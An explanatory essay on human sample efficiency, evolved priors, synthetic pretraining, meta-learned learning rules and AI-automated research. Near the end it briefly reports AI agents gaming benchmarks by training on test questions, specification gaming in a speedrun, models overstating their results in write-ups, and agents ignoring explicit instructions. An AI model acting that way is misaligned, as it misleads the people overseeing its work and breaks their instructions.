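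Language is the most obvious candidate for a special adaptation. Apes can learn signs or symbols after long training, but they combine them in much simpler ways than a three-year-old does. The extra neurons alone might explain the difference, as might new connections between speech areas, better control of the voice, or a stronger interest in what others are trying to communicate. These explanations are hard to separate because no living animal has a human-sized primate brain without the other human traits.

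Languages have also changed to suit people. Each generation of children has to learn its language, so forms that children find hard to learn tend to disappear. This could make language easy to learn without any genetic change.

### Success without a better learner

People's achievements also depend on knowledge accumulated by earlier generations, so they can be a misleading measure of how well one brain learns. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* reports that brains have shrunk somewhat in the past 10,000 years. Almost all the differences between a Stone Age camp and a rocket laboratory therefore came from culture, not further brain growth.

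Culture might explain the earlier divergence from other apes too. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that other animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die, and that humans pulled ahead once they could pass on a substantial amount. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the ability to pass on knowledge was what had been missing. It notes that many animals teach or imitate, and that about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of monkey cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing.

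As an alternative, it proposes that culture started a second evolutionary search, in which practices such as using fire vary and spread from brain to brain much faster than genes can. Our ancestors may already have learned well enough for this and only needed to stumble on the first practices worth copying. In that case, the most important change may not have been genetic.

This is only a possibility, and it can't be the full explanation. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have access to human culture but don't learn to talk or count as children do, so some of the difference between individual learners is clearly genetic. But that difference may be a result of culture as well as a cause of it. Once knowledge was worth copying, selection would have favoured children who were good at copying it. This selection would have continued for perhaps 10,000 generations, so a modern child's talent for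 learning from others is poor evidence about how the process began.

If culture explains much of what humans have achieved, individual humans may be less far ahead of other apes at learning than those achievements suggest. A small genetic step would then be less surprising, but also weaker evidence that scale produces general intelligence. Larger brains and richer culture developed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

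### Skills too new for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, draws a different conclusion from how recent some human abilities are. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he accepted that evolution may have given people strong priors for vision, hearing and movement, which were useful to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He remembers recognising cars well enough to drive when he was five, although a child that age is mostly at home and sees little variety. But our ancestors didn't need language, mathematics or programming until recently. AI models already outperform the average person at all three, yet people still learn them better than models do. Sutskever infers that people have "better machine learning, period", not a complicated prior for each skill.

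The argument is convincing for programming, which is less than a century old, too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for it specifically. It is weaker for language. Nobody knows when language began, but if it is as old as our species, selection has had about 10,000 generations to work on it. Sutskever himself puts more weight on mathematics and programming.

Old priors may also help people learn new skills, as with rocket engineering. A sense of number like that of newly hatched chicks could give a child a start in arithmetic. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages to suit the minds they already had, and discarded many versions that were too confusing, which makes Python easier for a newcomer to learn. So how quickly people learn these subjects doesn't measure general learning ability alone, though it is hard to believe that old priors and good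 notation fully explain that speed.

If Sutskever is right that people have a better learning algorithm, evolution still produced it, so it is as much an evolved prior as a fear of snakes. His argument, like Byrnes's about rocket engineers, is evidence that an important part of the prior is general and perhaps short, but not that evolution found it easily. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that a machine could learn as well as people do, but he allows that individual neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make such a machine harder to build.

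### The brain that evolution scaled up

If the last step from ape to human was almost entirely an increase in scale, it would be a poor explanation of why people need so little data. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla scaling law that even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data as today's models, so merely tripling a network's size should reduce the need for data by much less. The law may not apply to brains, but if it is a reasonable guide, most of our advantage over machines must come from a brain design that apes would already have had.

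*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) finds that the human neocortex isn't exceptionally large relative to the rest of the brain. Its share of the brain increased once, at the origin of the group that includes tarsiers, monkeys and apes, more than 50 million years ago. The cerebellum's share increased later, in apes, but still long before the first humans.

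A brain that is easy to enlarge also has to evolve. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 35 kilograms by Herculano-Houzel's rule, so our ancestors could have that many neurons only because earlier primates had evolved a more compact way of adding them. The brain's methods of learning also had to keep working as it grew, which isn't automatic. AI went through something similar. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Researchers spent years in the first period finding a kind of network that was worth enlarging, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that language models needed nothing but more computers and data.

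The last step may also have been quick partly through luck, since only a species that completed it could ask how long it took. But even if the last step was typical and easily repeated, we could infer little from it about how much evolutionary search the earlier steps required. More than 99 percent of the time from the first neurons to today had passed when *Homo* appeared, and nobody knows how much of the search before then was needed to produce a brain that could become human by growing larger.

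## Giving machines useful priors through pretraining

Engineers can copy a trained network's weights as often as they like, so they can pretrain a network on one kind of data and use it as the starting point for learning a new task. If they choose the pretraining data well, the network may need fewer examples of that task.

### A language model that had never seen language

Language models normally pretrain on human text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, instead trained a transformer with 295 million parameters entirely on the output of small random programs. They call the programs synthetic languages, although these have no words or meanings, and they call the network the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM). Each program works as follows:

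1. It has between 8 and 32 nodes, and each node holds a number between −1 and 1. Every node takes its input from a random selection of two to eight nodes.
2. At each step, most nodes compute a new number from their inputs. A node's formula comes from one of six families, including polynomials, decision trees and tiny neural networks. Most programs also add a little random noise.
3. A few nodes update only every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, up to 64, and keep their number in between. They create patterns that last a long time, as a topic does in text.
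4. The program outputs one byte per step. A byte is eight binary digits, and each of the first eight nodes supplies one digit, depending on whether its number is above or below zero. The other nodes stay hidden but influence later bytes.

Every training sequence came from a new program, so memorising any particular program was useless. To predict a sequence, the network had to work out from the bytes so far what sort of program was producing them. The ideal way to do this is Bayesian inference:

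P(next byte) = sum over all programs of P(program, given the bytes so far) × P(next byte, given that program and the bytes so far)

At the start of a sequence, many programs fit the data and the prediction is vague. As the sequence continues, most of them no longer fit. No network can compute this sum over programs exactly, but training rewards a good approximation because the ideal predictor has the smallest average error. PFLM therefore learns a way of learning that it can use on a new sequence without changing its weights.

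Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured its uncertainty in bits per byte. A model with no information about the text would score 8 bits, because a byte has 256 possible values. After a million bytes, PFLM's uncertainty was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language, which is like choosing among two to five equally likely bytes. The scores aren't directly comparable between languages, because a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, which a person would take in in 100 hours at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour.

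After 8,192 examples, the model could also pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. It was right 97 percent of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68 percent of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. People also find close numbers harder to compare, and psychologists often treat this pattern as the mark of an innate number sense. PFLM showed the pattern even though nothing in its prior is specifically about number. Newly hatched chicks, however, noticed changes in number without thousands of examples.

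Some of the results are less impressive than they sound. When predicting whether each successive whole number is prime, the model seems to have learned little more than the simplest regularities. It needed 0.28 bits per number, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of primes, but a predictor that also rules out even numbers would need about 0.30.

The prior's benefit is easier to judge by comparing PFLM with PPMd, an ordinary compression program that also predicts each byte from earlier ones but has no training before it sees a file. On source code, PFLM needed 1.54 bits per byte and PPMd needed 1.82, a saving of 15 percent. The saving was 6 percent on protein sequences. On DNA, PFLM needed 1.94 bits and the best of three simple methods needed 1.99. The prior helps on very different kinds of data, but it saves far less than whatever lets children learn a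 language from so few words.

Predicting bytes also falls far short of a child's command of language. A model can greatly reduce its error by learning spelling, common words and the standard phrases of encyclopedia articles. A three-year-old can answer questions, follow instructions and talk about what is in the room. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also acknowledge that PFLM predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models do.

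### The price next to evolution's

Training a network takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. PFLM treats each byte as one token and trained on 150 billion of them, so its training took about

6 × (3 × 10^8) × (1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

This estimate is a minimum because the formula leaves out the computation needed to relate each byte to distant earlier ones, and the longest training sequences had about a million bytes. Still, the training ran on four Nvidia H100 chips, and the estimate is less than a thousandth of Cotra's 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime. The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is 3 × 10^20 times the training estimate.

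The comparison makes pretraining look better than it should, since evolution produced entire brains with much better priors. It also leaves out people's search for good settings. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings for their random programs according to how well the trained models predicted natural language, and they included slow nodes so that the output would have long-range patterns like those in text. Human knowledge about language therefore entered the prior even though the model was trained on no text.

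That knowledge might amount to very few bits. Picking the best of 1,000 settings, for example, would have supplied at most 10 bits. But finding even a few bits can take many trials, as Singh and colleagues found when they searched for reward functions. Even so, a million discarded versions of PFLM would have brought the total to only 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The bigger unknown is whether this kind of search could ever find a prior as good as a child's.

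### Cellular automata before ordinary text

A more practical use of synthetic data is to train on it briefly before ordinary pretraining, a stage called pre-pretraining. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated their data on a 12-by-12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours, and each sequence uses a new network with random weights. Lee and colleagues discarded sequences that the compression program gzip could shrink to half their size or less, because they considered these too predictable.

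They trained language models on 164 million tokens of this data and then on web text, mathematics or code. These models ended with 4 to 6 percent lower perplexity than models that skipped the first stage, and they reached those models' final performance 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Perplexity measures how many equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among.

The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of text. With a 1.6-fold speedup, it needed only about 61 billion tokens to match the ordinary model, so 164 million synthetic tokens seem to have reduced the text needed by about 37 billion tokens. In a test with smaller models, the synthetic data worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of text.

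Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. Lee and colleagues found that resetting these layers to random weights removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part of the model. This fits the idea that the models had learned to look back through a sequence for its hidden rule. Training first on fairly predictable automata helped more with code, while more chaotic ones helped more with web text.

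Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, cast doubt on much of this. They reproduced the effect, with a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity. Then they reduced the spread of the random numbers that represent each token before training, from 1 to 0.02. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0 percent, and the cellular automata no longer helped. They didn't tune the amount of synthetic data for the new setting, but the result suggests that the automata had partly been compensating for poorly chosen starting values.

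Stern and colleagues also compared methods that used the same total computation. Devoting part of it to synthetic data never improved text prediction, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and had to be repeated many times in training.

Synthetic data did help when it was added to the text training rather than replacing part of it. With 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, models that first trained on automata or nested brackets predicted text better than the best models without this extra training. With a billion tokens, the advantage disappeared, which makes pre-pretraining unattractive to a company with trillions of tokens. But children also learn from little language, and evolution shaped their brains before they were born, so extra training followed by a small amount of text is the closer analogy. A general prior does help in that case, though Stern and colleagues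 describe the differences as small.

### Distilling a preference for simple rules

The random programs and automata affect a network's prior indirectly. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to install a particular prior, a preference for languages with simple rules.

They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One example is AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They wrote a program that builds such rules out of a few basic operations and produces simple rules more often than complicated ones. Training then repeated four steps:

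1. Generate a new language, with some strings for training and others for testing.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.

The original network never has to know any one language. Its weights become a good starting point for learning whichever language comes next.

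McCoy and Griffiths tested the specially trained network on 56 languages that hadn't appeared in its training. It came close to matching a Bayesian program designed for the task, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as that program to do as well. The specially trained network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, compared with between a minute and seven days for the Bayesian program.

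The gains were much smaller on real English. With 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, perplexity fell only from 19.75 to 19.67. The prior helped more when data was scarce, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2, or 11 percent, for a small network trained on about 270,000 words. The network was also better at repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which resemble the rules of the formal languages.

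The network may not have acquired a preference for simplicity, however. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) found that training on mostly complicated languages worked just as well, and that training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't develop counters, which are circuits that track how many times something has occurred. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the training installs useful parts such as counters, which the network can then use to learn other languages.

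*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a good starting point isn't a Bayesian prior, because nothing in the later training continues to favour simple rules. A ready-made counter is still a prior in the broader sense of an inductive bias, but the paper's experiments show that the difference matters. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each new language after 15 or fewer passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

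The network also learned some rules only partly. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network could predict where a string should end if it had up to 38 As, but no more. The Bayesian program found the exact rule, which works for any number of As.

### Priors that wear off

Stern and colleagues saw similar forgetting. Their models learned to predict cellular automata in the first stage, then began to lose that ability as soon as they started training on text. Making 5 percent of every batch synthetic prevented the forgetting but didn't reliably improve the models' predictions of text.

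By contrast, thousands of impossible events had no effect on object permanence in Wood and colleagues' chicks. In the network experiments, the prior exists only in the starting weights, which later training can overwrite. An evolved prior can also be in the architecture, the learning rule or the rewards, which keep affecting what an animal learns throughout its life. PFLM avoids overwriting its prior because its weights never change after pretraining, but its training covered contexts of only about a million bytes.

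Researchers can also try to evolve the starting weights. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) describe an "initialization genome", a small set of numbers that determines the average and spread of a network's random weights at each position. They generate a network from each genome and briefly search for a combination of connections that performs well when the rest are switched off. The genomes whose networks do best then produce the next generation. Unlike Shuvaev and colleagues' method, this one never copies learned weights back into the genome, so it is closer to natural selection. But Christopherson and colleagues have tried it only on a small set of handwritten digits, and they call the evidence preliminary.

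### Borrowing priors from people

Ordinary language models may already inherit some evolved priors, because they train on text that people wrote. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a learner who sees "1,2 -> 3" and has to guess what else is allowed. The learner might guess "3,4 -> 5", which continues along the number line, or "3,4 -> 3", because the original example also ended in 3. Human writing contains far more patterns of the first kind, so a network that learns to predict it should come to favour them too.

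Inheriting priors this way takes far less compute than repeating evolution. The 4 × 10^26 FLOP extrapolated for the largest training runs of 2026 is 250 trillion times less than the evolution anchor. This saving in compute is possible because evolution and human culture have already done the search, and the text reflects some of the results.

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining a crude form of evolution. He meant that both give a learner a starting point from which further learning becomes practical. An untrained network almost never solves a hard problem by chance, so rewarding its successes would teach it almost nothing. A pretrained network succeeds often enough to improve this way.

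The usual objection is that a genome is far too small to hold a pretrained model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, about 1,300 times the capacity of the human genome.

The objection is less damaging to synthetic pretraining. PFLM's weights take up about 590 megabytes at two bytes each, but the settings for its random programs fit in a short table. Anyone with those settings and the training code could produce a similar model. Retinal waves may work in a similar way, but no comparably short set of instructions can generate human text.

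Pretraining on text is a poor model of what evolution did, but it could still be a substitute, since a computer doesn't have to fit its prior into an egg cell. A large language model starts a new task with over a thousand times as much stored information as a genome can hold, yet by Patel's account it still needs far more examples than an educated person. Much of what it stores must therefore be of little help in learning. Karpathy suspects that pretraining supplies both general problem-solving methods and a mass of memorised facts, and that the facts partly get in the way.

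Another possible reason is that text mostly records what people concluded. A driving manual describes what a competent driver does, but not the priors that let a teenager become one after 20 hours of practice. Two learners could write the same manual even if one had needed a thousand times more practice than the other, so a network trained to imitate the manual gets no direct information about the faster learner's priors.

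In a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes argues that machines still learn less efficiently than people, even with pretraining. As far as he knows, no existing general-purpose algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, building a self-driving car that way would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

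The post he was replying to argues that the hardware is more at fault than the algorithm. Tesla's widely used onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits it to a network with thousands of times fewer parameters than the brain has connections. The post gives a 60 percent probability that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would be a big improvement on today's systems, but two years is still hundreds of times more practice than a teenager needs.

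The same post describes a clearer success for pretraining. Dreamer 4, an AI system that learns to predict what will happen in Minecraft, trained on 2,500 hours of video, only 100 of which included the player's key presses and mouse movements. It still learned to predict the effects of actions almost as well as a version that had these inputs for all 2,500 hours. It had learned most of how the game's world behaves from the video alone, so it needed only a little data with recorded inputs to connect that knowledge to the controls.

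## Searching for learning algorithms by computer

Pretraining gives a network better starting weights, but people still design the learning algorithm that adjusts them. Researchers can also have a computer search for the algorithm, which is the closest engineers come to repeating what evolution did. Byrnes expects this to be impractical, mainly because each candidate takes so long to test. Several searches have now worked on a small scale, so we can examine how much computation they used and what they found.

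### Why the cost multiplies

Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, puts evolution's two nested loops into a computer program:

1. Propose a learning algorithm, or a change to the current one.
2. Start a fresh learner that knows nothing about its task, and let it learn with this algorithm for a set time, its "lifetime".
3. Score how well the learner did.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other tasks and other random starts, because one good score may be luck.
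5. Use the scores to choose the next proposal, and go back to step 1.

Steps 2 to 4 are the inner loop, and every candidate has to go through all of them:

cost = candidates × lifetimes per candidate × steps per lifetime × FLOP per step

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 candidates for 20 lifetimes each, and each lifetime has a million steps that take a million FLOP each. The search takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or 200,000 times as much as training one learner with the winning algorithm. If each lifetime took 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's figure for a person, the same search would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 500 times the estimate for the largest training runs of 2026.

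The outer loop also gets very little information for all this computation. Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, compares it to running a business when the only feedback on millions of decisions is one bit: whether you go bankrupt. The inner loop learns much faster because it gets frequent, detailed feedback, but it may be learning the wrong thing, and only the outer loop measures what matters. Engineers can greatly reduce the computation by shortening the lifetimes or using a quicker test, but they risk selecting algorithms that are good only at the quick test.

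### Clune's proposal and AutoML-Zero

In *AI-GAs*, the AI researcher Jeff Clune (2019) proposed automating the entire design of AI systems. He listed dozens of building blocks that people had devised for these systems and doubted that anyone would soon find all the missing ones, let alone combine them into a working system. An "AI-generating algorithm" would instead search for architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. Clune thought the environments were the hardest of the three and the least studied.

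Clune argued from the history of computer vision, where researchers used to design the parts of a system by hand until networks that learned those parts from data replaced them. He also argued that the method can work, because evolution had already produced general intelligence this way. But he accepted that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and that researchers would have to find out which of its features they could leave out. He thought this path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first. Language models have since improved greatly by scaling up a few human-designed building blocks, an approach that doesn't quite match either path.

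Anyone who runs such a search has to decide how many assumptions to build in. Hannun points out that each assumption might be wrong and rule out the best designs, but that a search with fewer assumptions wastes more computation on uninteresting designs. He suggests starting from a digital counterpart of the first large many-celled organisms, a stage that evolution took about 3.5 billion years to reach by his timeline. Biologists understand simple many-celled organisms fairly well, but nobody knows what the digital counterpart would be.

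Google's AutoML-Zero project, published in 2020, started with empty programs and used simulated evolution to fill them with basic mathematical operations. On small image-classification tasks, the search rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, and some refinements that people had also invented. This showed that blind search can find a real learning algorithm. But nearly all random programs learn nothing, so the search had to try an enormous number of them to get roughly as far as human researchers had in the 1980s.

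### A learning rule found by following gradients

Later searches for reinforcement learning algorithms, with which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, got more information from each lifetime. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used only toy environments to search for a learning rule. The rule they found also worked on Atari games, though not as well as the best human designs.

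Its successor, DiscoRL, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, is the best-known success in the field. Its learning rule is a second neural network, the meta-network, rather than a set of equations. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and produces targets for what the agent should do and predict. The agent's weights are then adjusted to bring its behavior and predictions closer to those targets.

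The meta-network started with random weights, so its targets were useless at first. The researchers let many agents learn from it, each in its own game, and calculated how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected the agents' rewards. From this calculation, called the meta-gradient, they could tell how to adjust every weight at once, whereas testing a mutation would have shown only whether that one change helped.

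The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had set in advance. By the end of the search, these predicted large rewards and how undecided the agent would be later, which could help it learn before the reward arrives.

Oh and colleagues ran the search on 57 Atari games and then on a larger set of 103 games and tasks. The resulting rules matched or beat the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks, including games not used in the search. They also worked for agents that were larger and trained on more data than those in the search. For these games, a fairly quick test could therefore predict how well an algorithm would do in the long run, contrary to the assumption behind Byrnes's objection.

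Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that the larger search ran on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours. Each core can perform at most about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the search used no more than 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of Cotra's estimate for one human lifetime. The smaller search used about 34 billion steps of play. Even if each step is a single frame, at 60 frames per second, that is 18 years of continuous play.

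The gain over human designs depends on the conditions. Gaspard tried the rule from the larger search on small agents that received a short list of numbers describing the game instead of images. DQN, a human-designed method from 2015, got higher average scores on four of the six games and control tasks. The agents in DiscoRL's search were larger and learned from images, so this isn't a test of the rule at its best. But the result suggests that the search found a rule suited to particular kinds of agent and task rather than a better way to learn in general.

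Gaspard also ran a much smaller search, which used 616 hours of GPU time and about 150 times fewer steps than the smaller DiscoRL search. The games were random neural networks, much as PFLM's data came from random programs. The final rule beat the random one it started from on all 26 test games, but DQN beat it on all six that people had designed. It was also unreliable. In *Space Invaders*, three of five agents scored almost as well as DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents trained with the original random rule. A single run this small can't show whether a longer search would have caught up with DQN.

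### Agents that change only by mutation

A search needs no inner loop if the agents don't learn. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute simulated populations of over 60,000 agents, each with a small neural network, in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). The agents lived on a grid, where they had to find food and water to survive and reproduce. Their networks changed only through random mutations when they reproduced, and the researchers gave the agents no goal or score.

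The agents evolved to forage by sight and to attack one another. John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* that some agents with a built-in compass also evolved to make long trips from the ocean onto land and back to collect what they needed. Useful behaviours often appeared in small worlds and then died out because of bad luck or a harmful mutation, but in large worlds they appeared reliably and lasted.

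A single high-end GPU can run tens of thousands of these agents, so this kind of evolution takes little computing power. But Cotra's worms outnumber the agents by more than 10^16 to one, and the agents evolved fixed behaviours, not a way of learning. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, says the aim is to find out what conditions particular behaviours need, not to offer a new way to engineer AI soon. He doesn't know whether evolving a virtual octopus would take a simulation of the whole world or just a small, well-designed one.

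### When evolution favours learning

Fixed behaviour has the advantage of working from birth, as Zador argued, but learning can make evolution's search easier. In Hinton and Nowlan's 20-connection model, learning helped by giving partly correct genomes an advantage.

In their simulation, the pressure to replace learning fades quickly as more connections are fixed correctly. Each organism had 1,000 tries at setting its open connections. One born with the right arrangement was 20 times as likely to become a parent as one that never found it, and each try used reduced this advantage slightly. For an organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones, fixing one more connection correctly raises expected fitness by almost half. When only one connection is still open, fixing it correctly raises fitness by only about 0.1 percent.

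*Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026) measured this effect in a system that evolves small formulas. Each formula's output goes to an ordinary learning method, which trains from scratch every time and passes nothing on to the next generation. The main task is to determine whether an even or odd number of inputs are negative. A formula that does this alone has to multiply all the relevant inputs together, but one paired with a learner can add them instead, and the learner finds which totals mean "even".

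With six relevant inputs, evolution alone failed in all 30 runs, but it succeeded in 22 when combined with a decision tree, a learner that splits the data with a series of yes-or-no questions. Learning without evolution also failed. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did worse than guessing when given the raw inputs.

Le then checked whether the formulas gradually took over the learner's work. In 44 of 63 combinations of problem and learner, learning instead contributed more over the generations. The formulas took over in only four, three of which had no separate learner. In one case with four relevant inputs, the best formula's accuracy without learning fell from 71 to 39 percent, while its accuracy with learning rose from 71 to 100 percent.

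So evolution can make an organism look less capable at birth while making it a better learner. This fits Byrnes's picture of a cortex that starts out useless, but the experiment's design favored that result. The formulas faced no penalty for learning, whereas a young animal uses up food and time and makes dangerous mistakes. Le cites Giles Mayley's earlier finding that evolution makes a learned ability innate only when learning it is enough of a burden. People had also designed the learners in advance, so the formulas evolved to suit a good learning algorithm, which is easier than evolving the algorithm itself.

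### AI systems that propose the ideas

Nearly all random mutations are useless, so another way to save computation is to propose better changes. A language model trained on most of the research literature can suggest plausible ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines such suggestions with evolutionary selection. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how it found learning algorithms for games with hidden information that beat the best existing ones.

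AI agents are already useful for making small improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, describes an agent that spent two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model maintained by Andrej Karpathy. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, those 20 cut the training time by about 11 percent, and Karpathy said he hadn't found them himself. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, entrants, most of them human, have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records, with an average cut of about 4 percent per record.

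Both cases are easy for a search because a test takes minutes and every small improvement shows up in the score. They also reward speed, which isn't the same as learning from less data.

Some recent models go beyond small adjustments. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 added new ideas to the leading solution, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had mostly shortened the training schedule, from 10.5 passes through the images to between 9 and 9.75.

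Inventing a new training method seems to be harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Epoch AI gave the same problem to models that had never seen the method's paper and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, though their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one.

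This test covered one method and a handful of models, and people don't always succeed at inventing a good training method either. But other tests had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original researchers rejected both results. The agents had ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring.

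By contrast, AI systems can carry out a known kind of training largely alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt. It also cites Anthropic's June 2026 statement that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. AI systems may already be well suited to finding brain-like sample efficiency if that needs only incremental work, but Epoch AI's test is more relevant evidence if it needs a paradigm shift.

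A clever searcher can also find ways to cheat. Clark's *ImportAI 449* describes a benchmark in which agents had to improve a language model through further training, and some trained it on the test questions. Gwern's outer loop is useful only if it measures the real goal. Natural selection had the advantage that an animal can't fake its number of surviving offspring.

Better proposals reduce the number of candidates to test, but not the computation needed to test each one. OpenRSI, a project that is building tests for AI researchers, plans a pretraining task in which each run uses 18,432 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the chips' top speed, that would be about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice the upper limit for the whole of the larger DiscoRL search.

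### The price compared with evolution's

DiscoRL used 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 3 × 10^18 times less than the evolution anchor. This comparison overstates DiscoRL's efficiency because its designers supplied everything except the learning rule.

The number of lifetimes is a better guide to how much compute a more ambitious search might take. Agents in DiscoRL lived for between 20 million and 200 million steps, so the 34 billion steps of the smaller search amount to between 170 and 1,700 lifetimes. At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, that many lifetimes would take between 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is roughly half to five times the estimate for the largest training runs of 2026 and at least 50 trillion times less than the evolution anchor.

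This estimate is closer to a lower limit than a forecast. It leaves out the extra computation for the meta-gradients and for simulating a world as rich as a child's. DiscoRL's rule is also only a modest improvement on the rules people had designed, and a much better learner could take far more lifetimes to find. Dupoux and colleagues expect their search to need millions of lifetimes. Meta-gradients also don't help if several new parts have to be in place before any of them improves learning.

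No search has yet found a learner with close to human sample efficiency. In DiscoRL's published Atari tests, each new agent trained for 200 million steps on one game, which is more than five weeks of continuous play. The search put little pressure on the rule to learn from less experience, because even the shortest-lived agents had 20 million steps.

Engineers could add that pressure by giving agents much shorter lives, but they might then learn very little from the scores. Gaspard's agents had to learn to swing a jointed arm up to a certain height. After 500,000 steps they almost never managed it, but after 4 million, four out of five did. A search that stopped the test at 500,000 steps would have scored this rule almost the same as one that produces no learning.

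## Copying evolved structure from brains and their development

A computer search for a better learning algorithm has to test a great many candidates, most of them useless. Evolution has already found an algorithm that works, and every human brain runs it, so engineers could try to copy it instead of repeating the search. Copying is often much less work than searching because engineers can examine a working example.

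A brain also contains everything its owner has learned, which isn't part of the evolved prior. To copy the prior itself, engineers would need five kinds of information:

- Wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which.
- Cell types, including the molecules that each type uses to send and receive signals.
- Learning rules.
- Reward circuits, which Byrnes places mainly in the Steering Subsystem.
- The developmental schedule.

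### From a block of tissue to a map

Most connectomes, which are maps of the brain's wiring, come from electron microscopes, because the thinnest branches of neurons are too fine for an ordinary light microscope. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe two methods. In one, a machine cuts the tissue into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and collects them on tape, and the microscope images each slice. In the other, the microscope scans the top of a block of tissue, a blade removes that layer, and the process repeats.

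Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume. Artificial neural networks trace each neuron through it and find the synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. These networks sometimes join two neurons by mistake or break one into pieces, so people have to check and correct the result, a step called proofreading.

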